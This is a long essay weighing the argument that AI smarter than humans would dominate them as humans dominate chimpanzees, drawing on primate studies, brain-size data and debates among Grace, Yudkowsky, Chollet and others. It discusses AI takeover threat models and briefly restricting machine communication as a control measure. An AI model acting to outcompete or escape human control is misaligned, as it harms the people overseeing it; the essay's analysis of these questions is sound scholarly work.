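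Grace infers that a machine only as intelligent as a human, with nothing but its own intelligence, would achieve about as much as Alice, and that being somewhat cleverer would not help much. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed more than a hundred thousand people and took several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, one of the most brilliant mathematicians of the century. In Grace's view, someone who expects a slightly superhuman machine to develop better weapons by itself has confused what one person can do with what a whole society can do.

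The AI safety researcher Joar Skalse offers a speculative hypothesis that humans are only about one and a half times as intelligent as other primates but are born with a capacity for complex language that no other species has. This would roughly fit what we observe, because language lets knowledge build up between generations. If the hypothesis is right, the gap in achievement between humans and chimpanzees is a poor guide to how far intelligence can vary, and AI systems might be geniuses without being incomprehensible to people. Skalse also thinks that gaining language may be a step that can happen only once.

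Throughout history, people with equal intelligence have often had unequal power. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) distinguishes intelligence, an individual's cognitive capacity, from *techne*, a broader ability to solve problems that includes the use of technology. Techne can grow enormously while intelligence stays much the same.

The conquest of the Chatham Islands, east of New Zealand, is one of the clearest cases of one group taking control of another's land, numbers and survival without being more intelligent. In 1835 about 900 Māori landed there with guns, killed perhaps 300 of the roughly 1,700 Moriori and enslaved most of the others. Both peoples descended from the same Polynesian settlers and had been apart for only a few centuries, far too short a time for their brains to have diverged. Weapons were not the only cause of the conquest, because the Moriori also had a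 long-standing law against killing and decided not to fight.

That counts against the claim that control always comes from superior intelligence, but it fits Yudkowsky and Soares's suggestion that a machine no smarter than a human genius could outcompete humanity.

Alice and Bob are both human, so comparing them holds the brain constant and varies the culture. The comparison can show that culture matters a great deal, but not that the brain matters little. Suppose power is a brain score multiplied by a culture score. If Alice and Bob both have a brain score of 3, but her culture score is 1 and his is 1,000, all the difference in their power comes from culture. Yet a machine with a brain score of 6 and Bob's culture would have a power of 6,000, twice Bob's. Grace anticipates something like this and replies that geniuses today live much as other people do. That is evidence about small differences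 in ability among people with the same kind of brain, but weaker evidence about larger differences.

### Replies in defence of intelligence

The simplest reply is that culture depends on cognitive abilities, including those for language, imitation and teaching. If evolution improved those abilities in humans, a change in the brain caused human power, although the change was not a general increase in problem-solving ability. Carlsmith's definition of intelligence includes learning, communicating and cooperating, so on his terms the cultural account explains how intelligence led to power.

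Attempts to raise apes among people support this. In 1931 Winthrop and Luella Kellogg took in an infant chimpanzee called Gua and raised her alongside their baby son for nine months. Gua was ahead of him at many physical tasks but never learned to speak. Keith and Catherine Hayes raised a chimpanzee called Viki from soon after birth, and after years of training she could say about four words. The most successful ape was Kanzi, a bonobo who learned to follow spoken English. He responded correctly to about 72 per cent of a set of 660 unfamiliar requests, slightly more often than a two-year-old girl, but the girl, unlike Kanzi, went on to learn far more. These apes lived surrounded by human culture and absorbed only a small part of it, so culture cannot account for human power without a brain able to take it in.

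Ngo considers why chimpanzees lack advanced culture in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. He thinks that they have pretty good general cognitive skills and social skills but seriously lack cultural ones, such as language and teaching. He gives rough probabilities for three explanations:

- Culture may not be worth much until a species is already capable in other ways (40 per cent).
- Evolution may have missed an opportunity, because it selects individuals and culture mostly benefits groups (45 per cent).
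- The skills may simply be too complicated to evolve without other abilities already in place (15 per cent).

If the first or third explanation is right, a species needs considerable ordinary intelligence before it can gain power through culture. If the second is right, chimpanzees might have been only a modest change away from much richer culture. Ngo calls his estimates very rough, and the experiments on apes and children don't show which explanation is correct.

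Learning from others may also make individuals cleverer. Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, compared Sumatran orangutans, which are sociable in the wild, with the more solitary Bornean ones. Both groups lived in similar zoo conditions, and the Sumatrans solved problems better. This fits the idea that animals with more opportunities to learn from others evolve greater general intelligence. However, the Sumatrans were also more cautious and less rough with objects, so temperament could explain part of their advantage. If the idea is right, culture and individual intelligence grew together in humans, and it may be impossible to separate their contributions to human power.

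Bostrom also notes in his 2014 book that isolated bands of hunter-gatherers have skills far beyond those of any other animal, though they have no part in modern science or the world economy. He takes this as evidence that human achievements owe a lot to better brains, and not just to membership of a giant collective intelligence. But even a small band inherits language, fire and hunting techniques from thousands of earlier people, and Bostrom grants in a footnote that this makes the evidence hard to interpret. Migliano and Vinicius (2021), in *The origins of human cumulative culture*, argue that human cultural abilities evolved as part of the hunter-gatherer way of life, in which people move between camps and live with others they are not related to. A typical band is therefore a small part of a larger network. To separate the effects of brains from those of culture, Bostrom would need people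 who had inherited no culture, and no such people have ever managed to live as a group.

*Superintelligence 8* quotes a different objection to Bostrom, from the computer scientist Ernest Davis. Bostrom attributes human power to a comparatively small increase in the size and complexity of the brain, but Davis argues that much larger increases had already taken place before humans appeared, without a comparable gain in power. This extends Carlsmith's point about chimpanzees and mice. Proponents of the cultural account can reply that only the last increase made culture possible.

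Another reply is to accept the cultural account and argue that it makes machines more dangerous, because they could pass on knowledge much better than people do. *Superintelligence 5* notes that digital minds could be copied as often as anyone liked, and that some kinds could share memories. Human students often end up less skilled than their teachers, but a copy of an expert program would lose nothing. In Henrich's formula, perfect copying reduces the loss α to zero, so even a small population would keep every technique it had and improve whenever a member had a good idea. Grace's best guess is that AI systems will easily outdo people at extracting information from humanity's stockpile and at coordinating, which she admits might leave the argument's conclusion much the same.

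Exact copies have a drawback, because improvement in the same formula comes from variation between learners. A thousand identical programs that had all learned the same things would have no more ideas to choose from than one. Machines would need to explore separately and then pool what they found.

### Chollet and Yudkowsky

In 2017 François Chollet, the software engineer who created Keras, a widely used tool for building neural networks, argued that an *intelligence explosion* is impossible. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems would rapidly design better and better successors. Yudkowsky answered him almost line by line in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded.

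Chollet located most human intelligence outside the brain. "We are our tools," he wrote, and he described individual brains as modules in a much larger system of books, computers, mathematics and other people. A bright person born 10,000 years ago would have had a small vocabulary, no writing and few mental challenges. Children who grow up in the wild, he said, never develop human intelligence. He argued that a machine with a superhuman brain would therefore be limited by its surroundings just as people are, and that if brains alone brought great power, people with exceptionally high IQs would already have it. In his view, only civilisation as a whole will create superhuman AI, over a long time.

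Yudkowsky usually answered by applying each argument to chimpanzees. Chimpanzees also depend on their environment, yet humans became much more intelligent than chimpanzees. If minds could do no more than the cleverest humans have done, then the failure of the cleverest chimpanzees to build rockets should have shown that nobody could walk on the Moon. All people have nearly the same kind of brain, so the differences among them are weak evidence of what a different kind could do.

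He also responded to the argument about feral children. The part of the brain that handles vision does not develop properly in a child who grows up in the dark, but this does not mean that the ability to see is stored in the light. Children have nearly always grown up around other people, so there was no selection pressure for a brain that could develop without them. Chollet's evidence is also weak, because reports of feral children are few and often unreliable, and some of the children may have had disabilities before they were abandoned.

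Yudkowsky's answer about chimpanzees succeeds against Chollet's more general claims. It shows that dependence on an environment puts no particular limit on intelligence and that a change in the brain can make an enormous practical difference, but it doesn't show how the change made that difference. Chimpanzees lack human culture as well as human brains, so a supporter of Henrich can accept everything Yudkowsky says about them.

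Yudkowsky's other evidence bears more directly on the disagreement, because it concerns single minds competing with accumulated knowledge. People have built up the theory of Go over many centuries, and no one could invent all of it alone and then defeat a professional. DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules, played against itself for three days and surpassed every human player. Groups also do not always gain much from additional members. Yudkowsky mentions a 1999 chess match in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who coordinated their moves online with the help of four strong players.

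AlphaGo Zero is a counterexample to the claim that no single system can outdo what a civilisation has learned. But a Go program can easily play millions of games against itself, and the winner of each game is known immediately. Nobody could have discovered how to prepare manioc that way, because the harm takes years to appear and testing a method requires people to eat the result. How far the example extends depends on how much useful knowledge resembles Go. Learning alone is probably unusually effective in chess and Go and unusually ineffective in medicine.

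### A machine that joins an existing culture

The two accounts differ most in their predictions about a single machine somewhat more intelligent than any person. If individual intelligence produced human power, such a machine should soon have noticeably better technology than anyone else, even working alone. If culture did, the machine would be like a very talented newcomer. Grace argues that being twice as clever as everyone else would earn it a larger share of the technology that everybody can already buy, rather than give it technology twice as good.

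That share would also depend on how people treated the machine. A person's power today depends greatly on whether they have a job, money, legal rights or high office. A machine without any of these might do brilliant work and gain little from it, because its owners would sell the work and keep the proceeds. Grace thinks the machine would have no more reason to build up a separate store of knowledge than a household has to do so instead of going out to work.

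The household comparison seems weak for a machine that can be copied. Families don't build their own technology because they are too small, but a million copies of one program would be closer in size to a country. The program's owners could also keep valuable techniques secret, as companies and armies already do. If culture explains human power, the number of machines and the connections between them should matter more than how clever each one is.

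On the cultural account, machines that learn mainly by reading also still face some obstacles. Grace points out that people pick up customs and skills from those around them without anyone writing them down, and that a factory contains knowledge that even its owner may be unable to state. The Yandruwandha did not write down how to prepare nardoo. A machine might have to work alongside people for some time to learn such things, but it would have to learn each only once if it could pass the skill on to its copies.

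Skalse thinks the source of a machine's advantage affects what people could do about it. If the danger came from many machines of roughly human ability working together, their owners could restrict how the machines communicate and still get useful work from them. This precaution would not help against a single machine that was dangerous on its own. Others reply that a group of machines cleverer than any group of people would be about as hard to supervise as one brilliant machine. That is probably true once the machines are working together freely, but Skalse means the precaution to be taken before then.

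## Intelligence as a single scale with levels

Premise 3 of the argument from human dominance is that intelligence continues upward past the human level. "Upward" implies that minds can be ranked from lower to higher. Two popular drawings make that assumption look obvious.

### The line and the staircase

In *My Childhood Role Model*, on the site Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky complains that most people picture a scale of intelligence running from the village idiot to Einstein. When he lectured on the intelligence explosion, he often drew a line with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein near the left end, and continued it to the right. He puts the two humans side by side because they have the same brain parts, with perhaps some minor genetic differences, whereas a chimpanzee is much further from both in what he calls "brain-design-distance".

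The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the drawing at a conference in 2006 and objected that Einstein should be far off to the right. Yudkowsky thinks the right side belongs to minds like a Jupiter Brain (a planet-sized computer) or Deep Thought (the computer in Douglas Adams's comic novels), though he admits that this is generalising from fiction. A reader at Overcoming Bias suggested that Hofstadter may have objected because the line changes from solid to dotted. That change usually separates data from projection, so he may have thought the last real mind should be where the solid part ends.

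In a 2015 post on his blog, Wait But Why, Tim Urban drew intelligence as a staircase. Animals and humans stand on the lower steps, and the steps above humans are empty. A machine two steps above us would exceed us by as much as we exceed chimpanzees, and we could not understand what it did even if it tried to explain. Near the top, a machine would be to us as we are to ants. In a footnote, Urban says he placed the animals without numerical data, just to get the concept across.

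The animals and people in these drawings are real, but nobody measured the gaps between them, and the levels above humans are imaginary. When Urban calls the gap between chimpanzees and humans tiny, he is comparing a real difference with a range he made up. He could have drawn any number of steps above humans without contradicting what is known about animals.

A ladder of minds needs three things:

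- *Ordering.* Of any two minds, one is higher than the other, or they are level.
- *Distances.* It makes sense to ask whether one gap is larger than another.
- *Breaks.* The scale divides into levels, and a mind on one level cannot follow or resist a mind on the next.

Premise 3 requires only some kind of ordering. Premise 4 also requires distances on the scale, because it uses the chimpanzee–human gap as a measure. Urban's claim that we could never understand the machine requires breaks in the scale as well.

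### Putting minds in order

Aristotle ranked living things by their degree of perfection and put humans at the top. This ranking became known as the *scala naturae*, or ladder of nature, and a version of it persisted after Darwin. In 1965 the psychologist M. E. Bitterman still described what happens "as we ascend the phyletic scale". He had given learning problems to goldfish, turtles, pigeons, rats and monkeys, and classed their performance as either "fishlike" or "ratlike". Turtles were ratlike on spatial problems and fishlike on visual ones, so they did not fit at a single level of his scale.

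William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell criticized this way of thinking in a 1969 paper on the scala naturae. Macphail (1987) explains their objection in *The comparative psychology of intelligence*. Evolution forms a branching tree, with every living species at the tip of a branch and none higher than another. Rats did not descend from goldfish, so comparing the two cannot reveal the stages through which rat intelligence evolved. Urban repeated the mistake in a lecture, reported by Knowledge at Wharton, when he spoke of machines rising above us on the "evolutionary ladder".

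Even if the objection about ancestry is right, rats could still be cleverer than goldfish. Macphail thought it reasonable to call one species more intelligent than another if it could solve a wider range of problems, but he argued that experiments had not shown any difference in intellect among non-human vertebrates. For example, Bitterman had retracted his claim that goldfish never improve at a task in which the experimenter keeps switching which choice earns a reward. Macphail attributed human superiority to an inborn capacity for learning language. He recommended treating all other vertebrates as equally intelligent until somebody showed otherwise, which would put the mouse and the chimpanzee at the same point on Yudkowsky's line.

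Later evidence from primates makes that hard to accept. Simon Reader, Yfke Hager and Kevin Laland (2011) compared 62 primate species on how often researchers had reported innovation, learning from others, tool use, deception and the extraction of hidden food. Species that did well on one measure tended to do well on the others, and a single factor accounted for about 65 per cent of the variation. This supports a rough ranking of primates, but it doesn't show that octopuses or computer programs belong on the same scale.

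Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, rejects any single ordering of intelligence. He compares the usual view to a scale of loudness, on which a mouse is quiet, a genius is loud and a superintelligence would be louder still. He says nobody has evidence for ranking animals as different as a parrot, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is much worse than people at other kinds of thinking.

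Some invented scores show how much of an ordering this leaves. Suppose minds have only two abilities, memory and planning, and we combine them in three different ways:

| Mind | Memory | Planning | Memory counts nine times as much | Both count equally | Planning counts three times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squirrel | 9 | 1 | 8.2 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| Chimpanzee | 5 | 4 | 4.9 | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| Human | 7 | 10 | 7.3 | 8.5 | 9.3 |

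The squirrel comes first, second or last depending on the weights. The human ranks above the chimpanzee in every column because it scores higher on both abilities. Mathematicians call this a *partial order*, in which some pairs have a definite ranking and others have none until somebody chooses the weights.

The more abilities are compared, the fewer pairs of minds have a definite ranking. If abilities were unrelated, the chance that one of two randomly chosen minds beat the other at everything would be 1 in 2 with two abilities, 1 in 16 with five and 1 in 512 with ten. If all abilities rose and fell together, every pair would have a definite ranking. Kelly would therefore be right if abilities were unrelated, but among primates they are related.

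Russell replies to Kelly that chimpanzees may have better short-term memory than humans but are still at our mercy. The same reply applies equally well to squirrels. He also argues that a machine could exceed humans "in all relevant dimensions" and would then be smarter by any standard.

Yudkowsky and Soares concede that intelligence is not a scalar, meaning a quantity that a single number can express. The online supplement to their book answers "No" to the question *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?* and adds that more intelligence may not always bring more power. But animal intelligence isn't a scalar either, and humans still far surpass chimpanzees, so they think a similar gap could open between machines and people. This is a sound reply to anyone who thinks that many dimensions make such a gap impossible, but it relies on the same single example of humans surpassing other animals.

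Yudkowsky and Soares have a better argument on another page, *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?* A peregrine falcon can dive at 240 miles an hour, and a sperm whale can dive miles below the surface, but people have built machines that go faster than the falcon and deeper than the whale. Someone with a notebook can also keep track of more acorns than a squirrel. An ability to learn and invent can make up for many missing abilities, so it deserves more weight than memory for acorns, and the weights in the table are less arbitrary than they look. But Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no formal way to measure how general an intelligence is. They can say that humans are more general than mice, and that the Go program AlphaGo, whose methods also worked for chess and video games, was more general than the chess program Deep Blue, but not by how much.

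### How far apart minds are

Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) tries to put numbers on Yudkowsky's line with the *encephalization quotient*, which compares an animal's brain size with the size expected for its body. Mice score about 0.5, chimpanzees 2.5 and humans 7.5. Which gap looks larger depends on whether we divide or subtract the scores, and nothing about the animals determines which we should do. A chimpanzee's score is five times a mouse's and a human's is three times a chimpanzee's, so the gap between mouse and chimpanzee looks larger by division. By subtraction, the gap between chimpanzee and human looks larger, at 5 points compared with 2.

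Yudkowsky's own measure, the difference in brain design, also depends on the level of detail. Mice and Einstein have the same main brain parts too, as a commenter at Overcoming Bias points out, so comparing only those parts makes even the distance between them tiny.

Chess is unusual in having a consistent unit for differences in skill. In the Elo rating system, a player rated 400 above an opponent should score about ten times as many points as the opponent does, wherever the two are on the scale. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* puts beginners at about 800 and the world champion at about 2,800. Chess programs took roughly forty years to climb from 1,300 to 2,800. A checkers program could challenge a respectable amateur in 1952, but none beat the second-highest-rated player in history until 1994. Go programs took about 25 years to cross most of the human range. If the village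 idiot and Einstein were next to each other on the scale of intelligence, programs should have crossed the gap much faster.

Human performance varies widely in other fields too. A 1957 study of research laboratories found that the most productive scientists often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. AI Impacts concludes that the human range is large compared with the space below it, but warns that learning, or skills unrelated to intelligence, may explain part of the spread. Its best examples are also board games. A mouse cannot play chess, so we can use Elo ratings to measure the distance from a beginner to a champion, but not to compare it with the distance from a mouse to a chimpanzee. The programs in these examples each played a single game, so their progress is weak evidence of how quickly a more general system would cross the human range.

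Go programs moved quickly from below professional level to beating a world champion. Slate Star Codex notes that as late as September 2015 no program had ever beaten a professional in a fair game, and that six months later AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a many-time world champion, four games to one.

*Making or breaking a thinking machine* explains how people with such similar brains can perform so differently. Grace (2015) imagines rocket cars that look almost identical, though some do hundreds of miles an hour and others barely move. A slow one may only have a broken fuel tank, which someone could mend in an afternoon. An inventor whose own car has just reached two miles an hour has far more work left, because the broken rocket car already contains nearly all the design work. Similarly, the cleverest people may have fewer faults in a design that everyone shares.

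Grace suggests that harmful mutations could be such faults. Each generation adds new ones and natural selection removes some, so people would vary in intelligence even if the basic design were very hard to improve. She adds that a dead person's brain can closely resemble a living one, yet machines that could do only as much as a dead person were not close to matching a living person's abilities.

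Her argument removes a reason to expect machines to move quickly from ordinary human ability to genius, but it does not show that they will move slowly or that their ability has a ceiling. In a comment under the essay, Grace says she thinks AI far beyond human abilities is likely.

How widely human abilities vary also matters to Chollet's objection that people with exceptionally high IQs do not have great power. Yudkowsky answered that all people have nearly the same kind of brain. That answer is weaker if their abilities still differ a great deal, though a defender could still say that a genius is only one person among billions.

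Slate Star Codex considers the possibility that humans are so far beyond other animals that even the differences among humans are huge. It uses an invented scale on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. If a project took five years to reach the chimpanzee and continued at the same rate, it would need another 45 years to reach Einstein. But evolution would then have produced an enormous increase in a few million years, which suggests that intelligence is easy to scale up once the basic design exists. Hofstadter could therefore be right about Einstein's place on the scale, and intelligence could still go far beyond Einstein's.

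### Brain size as a physical scale

A physical quantity such as the number of neurons, the brain's signalling cells, might provide a firmer scale. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel developed a way to count them by dissolving a brain into an even soup, staining the cell nuclei and counting those in a small sample. With Frederico Azevedo and other colleagues (2009), she used it on the brains of four men and found an average of about 86 billion neurons.

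Herculano-Houzel had already found that brain weight rises faster with the number of neurons in some groups of mammals than in others. In rodents, a brain with ten times as many neurons weighs about 35 times as much, because the neurons are also bigger. In primates, it weighs only about ten times as much. A rodent would need a brain of roughly 35 kilograms to have as many neurons as a person. The human brain has about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its weight. She describes it as a scaled-up primate brain, "remarkable, yet not extraordinary".

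This is some of the best biological support for premise 3. If evolution made the human brain largely by adding more of what other primates already had, there is no obvious reason why adding more would stop helping at the human amount. However, cell counts leave out how the cells connect, and differences in wiring could matter as much as differences in number.

Ranking minds by neuron count places some large animals above humans. An African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a person. About 98 per cent of them are in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps to control movement, so one might count only neurons in the cerebral cortex. Humans then rank above elephants, with about 16 billion, compared with fewer than 6 billion in the elephant. But researchers using a different counting method have estimated that the long-finned pilot whale has 37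 billion neurons in its cortex. If one excluded whales for some other reason, one would be choosing the measure to fit the belief that humans come first.

The encephalization quotient has a similar problem. In *Anagenetic Theory in Comparative Psychology*, Greenberg (1995) replies to Hodos and Campbell by defending it as an objective way to rank species. It does measure brain and body size objectively, but it ranks some capuchin monkeys well ahead of chimpanzees and gorillas.

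A scale of brain size means more if it predicts what animals can do. Evan MacLean and colleagues (2014) tested this on 567 animals of 36 species, including apes, monkeys, elephants, dogs, rodents and birds, but not humans. In one task, an animal learned to take food from an opaque cylinder through an opening at the side. The researchers then swapped in a transparent cylinder, and the animal had to stop itself from reaching straight for the food and bumping into the wall. In the other, the animal watched a person hide food in the same place several times and then move it somewhere else, and had to resist searching the old place.

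Species with larger brains scored higher, and absolute brain size predicted scores better than brain size relative to body size. Sol and colleagues found that relative size was the better predictor among mammals released in new places. Which measure seems right therefore depends on what one wants to predict.

Ravens complicate the result further. When Kabadayi and colleagues (2016) gave ravens the cylinder task, every bird passed every trial, as the chimpanzees had, with a brain less than a twentieth of the size. The task also could not show that a person or machine was more intelligent than a chimpanzee, because chimpanzees have already reached the maximum score of 100 per cent.

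In December 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, showed an AI conference a graph of mammals' brain weights against their body weights. Most species lay near one line, but the hominids, humans and their extinct relatives, lay along a steeper one. Sutskever argued that AI developers, who were running short of new text to train on, would need new ways to improve their systems. He took the graph as a precedent for finding a different kind of scaling.

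Hominid brains grew unusually large for their bodies. Between *Australopithecus*, a small-brained relative that lived about three million years ago, and modern humans, body weight rose by perhaps 60 per cent. By the usual rule for mammals, brain size should have risen by about 37 per cent, but it roughly tripled. The pattern is real, but it comes from a few closely related species, which are not independent cases.

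A scaling trend could support premise 3 only if its vertical axis measured general ability, and premise 4 only if it measured power. Herculano-Houzel's graphs relate neuron numbers to brain weight, and Sutskever's relates brain weight to body weight. Only MacLean's study measured performance, and chimpanzees can get the top score on its scale. Someone who extended any of these lines past humans could predict how heavy a larger brain would be, but not its general ability or power.

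### Where one level would end and another begin

Even a scale with good measurements might rise continuously rather than in distinct levels. Greenberg describes several attempts to divide animal minds into levels. One psychologist arranged learning abilities in eleven levels, from simple habituation to thinking. Another scheme had five levels of behaviour and put all primates on the highest. Greenberg thought this ignored the variety among primates, so he split that level into three: primates that do not use language, apes that do, and humans.

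Such schemes can help organise research, and Greenberg grants that classification always involves some subjective choices. But he got two extra levels by redrawing a boundary, without anyone discovering a new kind of mind, so counting the levels below us this way is no guide to how many are above us.

In another comment under her essay, Grace says that if a trait were useless below a certain level, there would be a real break, with most animals having either none of it or a lot, as with flight. She thinks intelligence seems to vary across a spectrum instead. That counts against a series of breaks among animals, but it doesn't rule out one between other animals and humans.

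Urban describes the best candidate for such a break. A chimpanzee can get used to seeing a skyscraper but, he says, will never understand that people built it. Even if he is right, his staircase is not evidence of a second break above humans.

### Strange intelligence

Machines fit on a single scale even less well than animals do. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There is no neutral way to list the vast number of possible goals and environments or decide how much each should count, so equally reasonable formulas might give the same system very different scores.

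They call human intelligence *familiar* and AI *strange* to make clear that humans are the point of comparison. A dog's mind is more familiar to us than an octopus's, but even an octopus has to find food and a mate, which a machine does not. They expect AI systems to continue to be superhuman at some tasks while making mistakes that hardly any person would make.

One of Chilson and Schwitzgebel's examples is the *adversarial image*, a picture altered so slightly that people don't notice the change, but an image-recognition program now identifies it as something else. They cite experiments from 2019 in which the programs responded consistently to real features of the images that people cannot see, contrary to critics who have taken such mistakes as proof that the programs understand nothing. Humans fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes that humans lack general intelligence. By the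 same reasoning, a machine's high score on an IQ test does not show that it has the other abilities that usually go with a high score in people.

This undermines the idea that machines must pass the chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein in turn. A system can be beyond Einstein in one respect and below the village idiot in another. The philosopher Susan Schneider, whose work Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on, warns that anyone waiting for a machine with a normal person's abilities as a sign that superhuman machines are next may be caught off guard.

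Uneven ability also makes superintelligence hard to define. Whether a system far exceeds the best humans at almost all cognitive tasks depends on which tasks are counted, and a list full of mathematics would give a different result from one full of housework. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think uneven systems are much more likely than machines that beat people at practically everything, because machines and brains work so differently.

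Their case against a single number is strong, but it does not rule out comparisons. They themselves say that chess programs are narrower than humans by "almost any plausible metric". When nearly every reasonable way of weighing abilities gives the same answer, it hardly matters which one we use, and nearly all of them could one day rank an AI above people.

### Abilities that matter in a contest

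Humans didn't need to be better than gorillas at everything to control them. Gorillas are better at climbing and at living off wild plants in a forest, but these abilities do little to protect the forest from people with chainsaws. Human control depended on a smaller set of abilities, including making tools, planning and cooperating in large numbers. Comparing fewer abilities also makes a definite ranking more likely, as the chances for two, five and ten abilities showed.

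Premise 3 can therefore be restated in a narrower form that doesn't assume a single scale of intelligence: *there could be machines that exceed humans at every ability that matters in a contest for control*. This version doesn't require a total score or distances between levels, and it is compatible with machines that remain very bad at many other things. It no longer includes the claim that we know what lies above us because we know what lies below. Its truth depends on how much room there is above human performance in planning, persuasion, engineering and any other relevant ability. That is a separate question for each ability, and none of these questions can be answered from the gap between chimpanzees and humans.

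Kelly would deny even this version. He argues that engineers cannot make one thing best at every task, and that two centuries after the industrial revolution no single machine beats an average person at everything physical. But he also says that machines as a class can beat an individual person's physical achievements. Tractors, cranes and lorries took over most heavy work, though none of them can do the others' jobs. A collection of specialised AI systems could likewise cover the whole list if they worked together well enough.

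The list is also hard to write in advance, because a contest can depend on an ability that nobody thought to include. By 2023 the best Go programs were far stronger than any human. Researchers trained another program to look for weaknesses in one of them, and it discovered that the stronger program failed to recognise the threat when groups of stones were slowly surrounded. Kellin Pelrine, a good amateur, learned the method and won 14 games out of 15 against a top program without computer help during play. People facing a strange intelligence might exploit similar gaps. But it took another program to find this one, and losing games during the search did no harm.

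## Whether the step from chimpanzee to human can be repeated

Premise 4 is that a being more capable than humans would have the kind of power over them that they have over other animals. It assumes that a gap like the one between chimpanzees and humans could occur again, with humans on the lower side. Human history fits either one jump in power or several as ability rises, so a critic who expects no second jump has to explain why only one was possible.

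### Steps from zero to one

Vinding thinks humans have two things that can be acquired only once. One is symbolic language, which lets people represent ideas such as gravity or natural selection and pass them on. The other is technology that each generation improves. Chimpanzees have neither, so humans went from zero to one, and anyone who comes later can only go from one to a larger number. For example, biologists have already discovered natural selection, so nobody can discover it again. Astronomers can already predict the planets' motions very accurately, so a cleverer astronomer could only refine the predictions.

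Vinding uses this mainly to argue against the idea that people would find superintelligent machines incomprehensible. He quotes Robin Hanson's view that goldfish fail to understand us because they cannot think abstractly at all. People can, and they also have sciences of computing, economics and behaviour that apply to many possible minds. He also quotes Ramez Naam, who takes the example of a *Matrioshka Brain*, a hypothetical computer that surrounds a star and uses all its energy. Physicists can already calculate limits on how much it could compute, and they know that two such computers around different stars could not exchange messages faster than light, whereas chimpanzees know nothing comparable about laptops.

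This is a good answer to Urban's claim that we could not understand a much more intelligent machine even if it tried to explain itself. It is less useful for resisting such a machine, since someone who knows the rules of chess knows a great deal about what a grandmaster cannot do but will still lose to one.

Quantitative differences can decide a contest, even if later improvements are "merely quantitative", as Vinding describes them. At the Battle of Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, British and Egyptian troops with machine guns and modern artillery lost about 50 men and killed more than 10,000 of their opponents. Both armies had language, firearms and technology inherited from earlier generations, and the British side's technology was only more advanced. Britain then dominated Sudan's government for more than half a century.

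Vinding's own chess figures point the same way. He cites estimates that a perfect player would have an Elo rating of about 3,600, roughly 700 points above the highest rating any person has reached, 2,882. Since about 2,500 points separate that person from a beginner, he infers that the room above the best humans is small compared with the human range. But a player rated *d* points below an opponent should score

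1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400))

points per game. For *d* = 718 this is 0.016, so the best human in history could expect fewer than two points from 100 games against the perfect player. (Chess programs have since passed 3,600 on lists that rate them against one another, though those ratings aren't strictly comparable with human ones.)

Speed could produce a similar advantage. A machine that thought a thousand times as fast as a person would do a year's thinking in under nine hours. In about four months, it could do as much thinking as one scientist working from 1687, when Newton published his laws of motion, until today. But research also involves waiting. If a fifth of research time is spent waiting for crops to grow or patients to recover, and that wait can't be shortened, then even infinitely fast thought would make research only five times as fast.

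Vinding argues against the expectation that one machine will suddenly outstrip the rest of the world, but he says this is no reason for complacency about AI. A reader can accept his account of language and technology and still expect large numbers of AI systems to outcompete people by doing more of what people already do.

### Universal explainers

A computer is *universal* if it can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. A cheap laptop and a supercomputer are both universal, and there is no higher kind of computer that can run programs they can't. David Deutsch, a physicist who helped to found quantum computing, thinks that minds are similar. He thinks people can explain anything that can be explained, so no mind can be of a higher kind than theirs.

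In *David Deutsch*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Deutsch argues that the brain is a universal computer, so its hardware limits our thinking only through speed and memory. If somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking. The astronomer Martin Rees has suggested that aliens might grasp something beyond quantum mechanics that we never could, just as apes cannot grasp quantum mechanics. Deutsch answers that whatever part of an alien brain did the grasping would be a kind of computer, so an artificial device could do the same job, and a person could have one added.

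Patel objected that more than a fifth of American adults had scored at the lowest level in a national literacy survey, meaning they could not reliably total a bank deposit slip. He doubted that they could have worked out the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch replied that so many people could not all have faulty hardware. He thought they lacked knowledge that their culture had never given them, and compared them to a friend who will never speak Mandarin because he will never want to enough. Patel was also unconvinced that anyone could expand human memory and speed so easily.

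Commenters on LessWrong raise further objections in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*. One points out that a computer is universal only if it has infinite memory, which no brain has. People cannot grasp a theory too large to fit in a human head, so the limit on memory also limits the kinds of theory they can understand. Another commenter says that with endless paper and time he could probably compute an enormous value of the Ackermann function, which grows very fast, but would not understand the result. Deutsch's supporters can quote Einstein's remark, "My pencil and I are more clever than I," but the commenter answers that the understanding then belongs to the person and the pencil together. In a further reply, a commenter doubts that we could ever know we are universal explainers, because we could not think of an idea that we are unable to think.

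Some arithmetic shows how little universality promises in practice. Suppose that a program takes one second on a computer that performs a billion simple operations a second. A clerk with a pencil performs one operation every ten seconds. The clerk needs

10⁹ operations × 10 seconds = 10¹⁰ seconds,

which is about 317 years without sleep, or 950 years of eight-hour days. If the clerk makes one slip in every 10,000 operations, the finished work will contain 100,000 mistakes. A language model with 100 billion adjustable numbers needs roughly 200 billion operations to produce a single word or part of a word. The clerk would spend about 63,000 years on each one, and would need 100 million sheets of paper to hold the model at a thousand numbers to a sheet.

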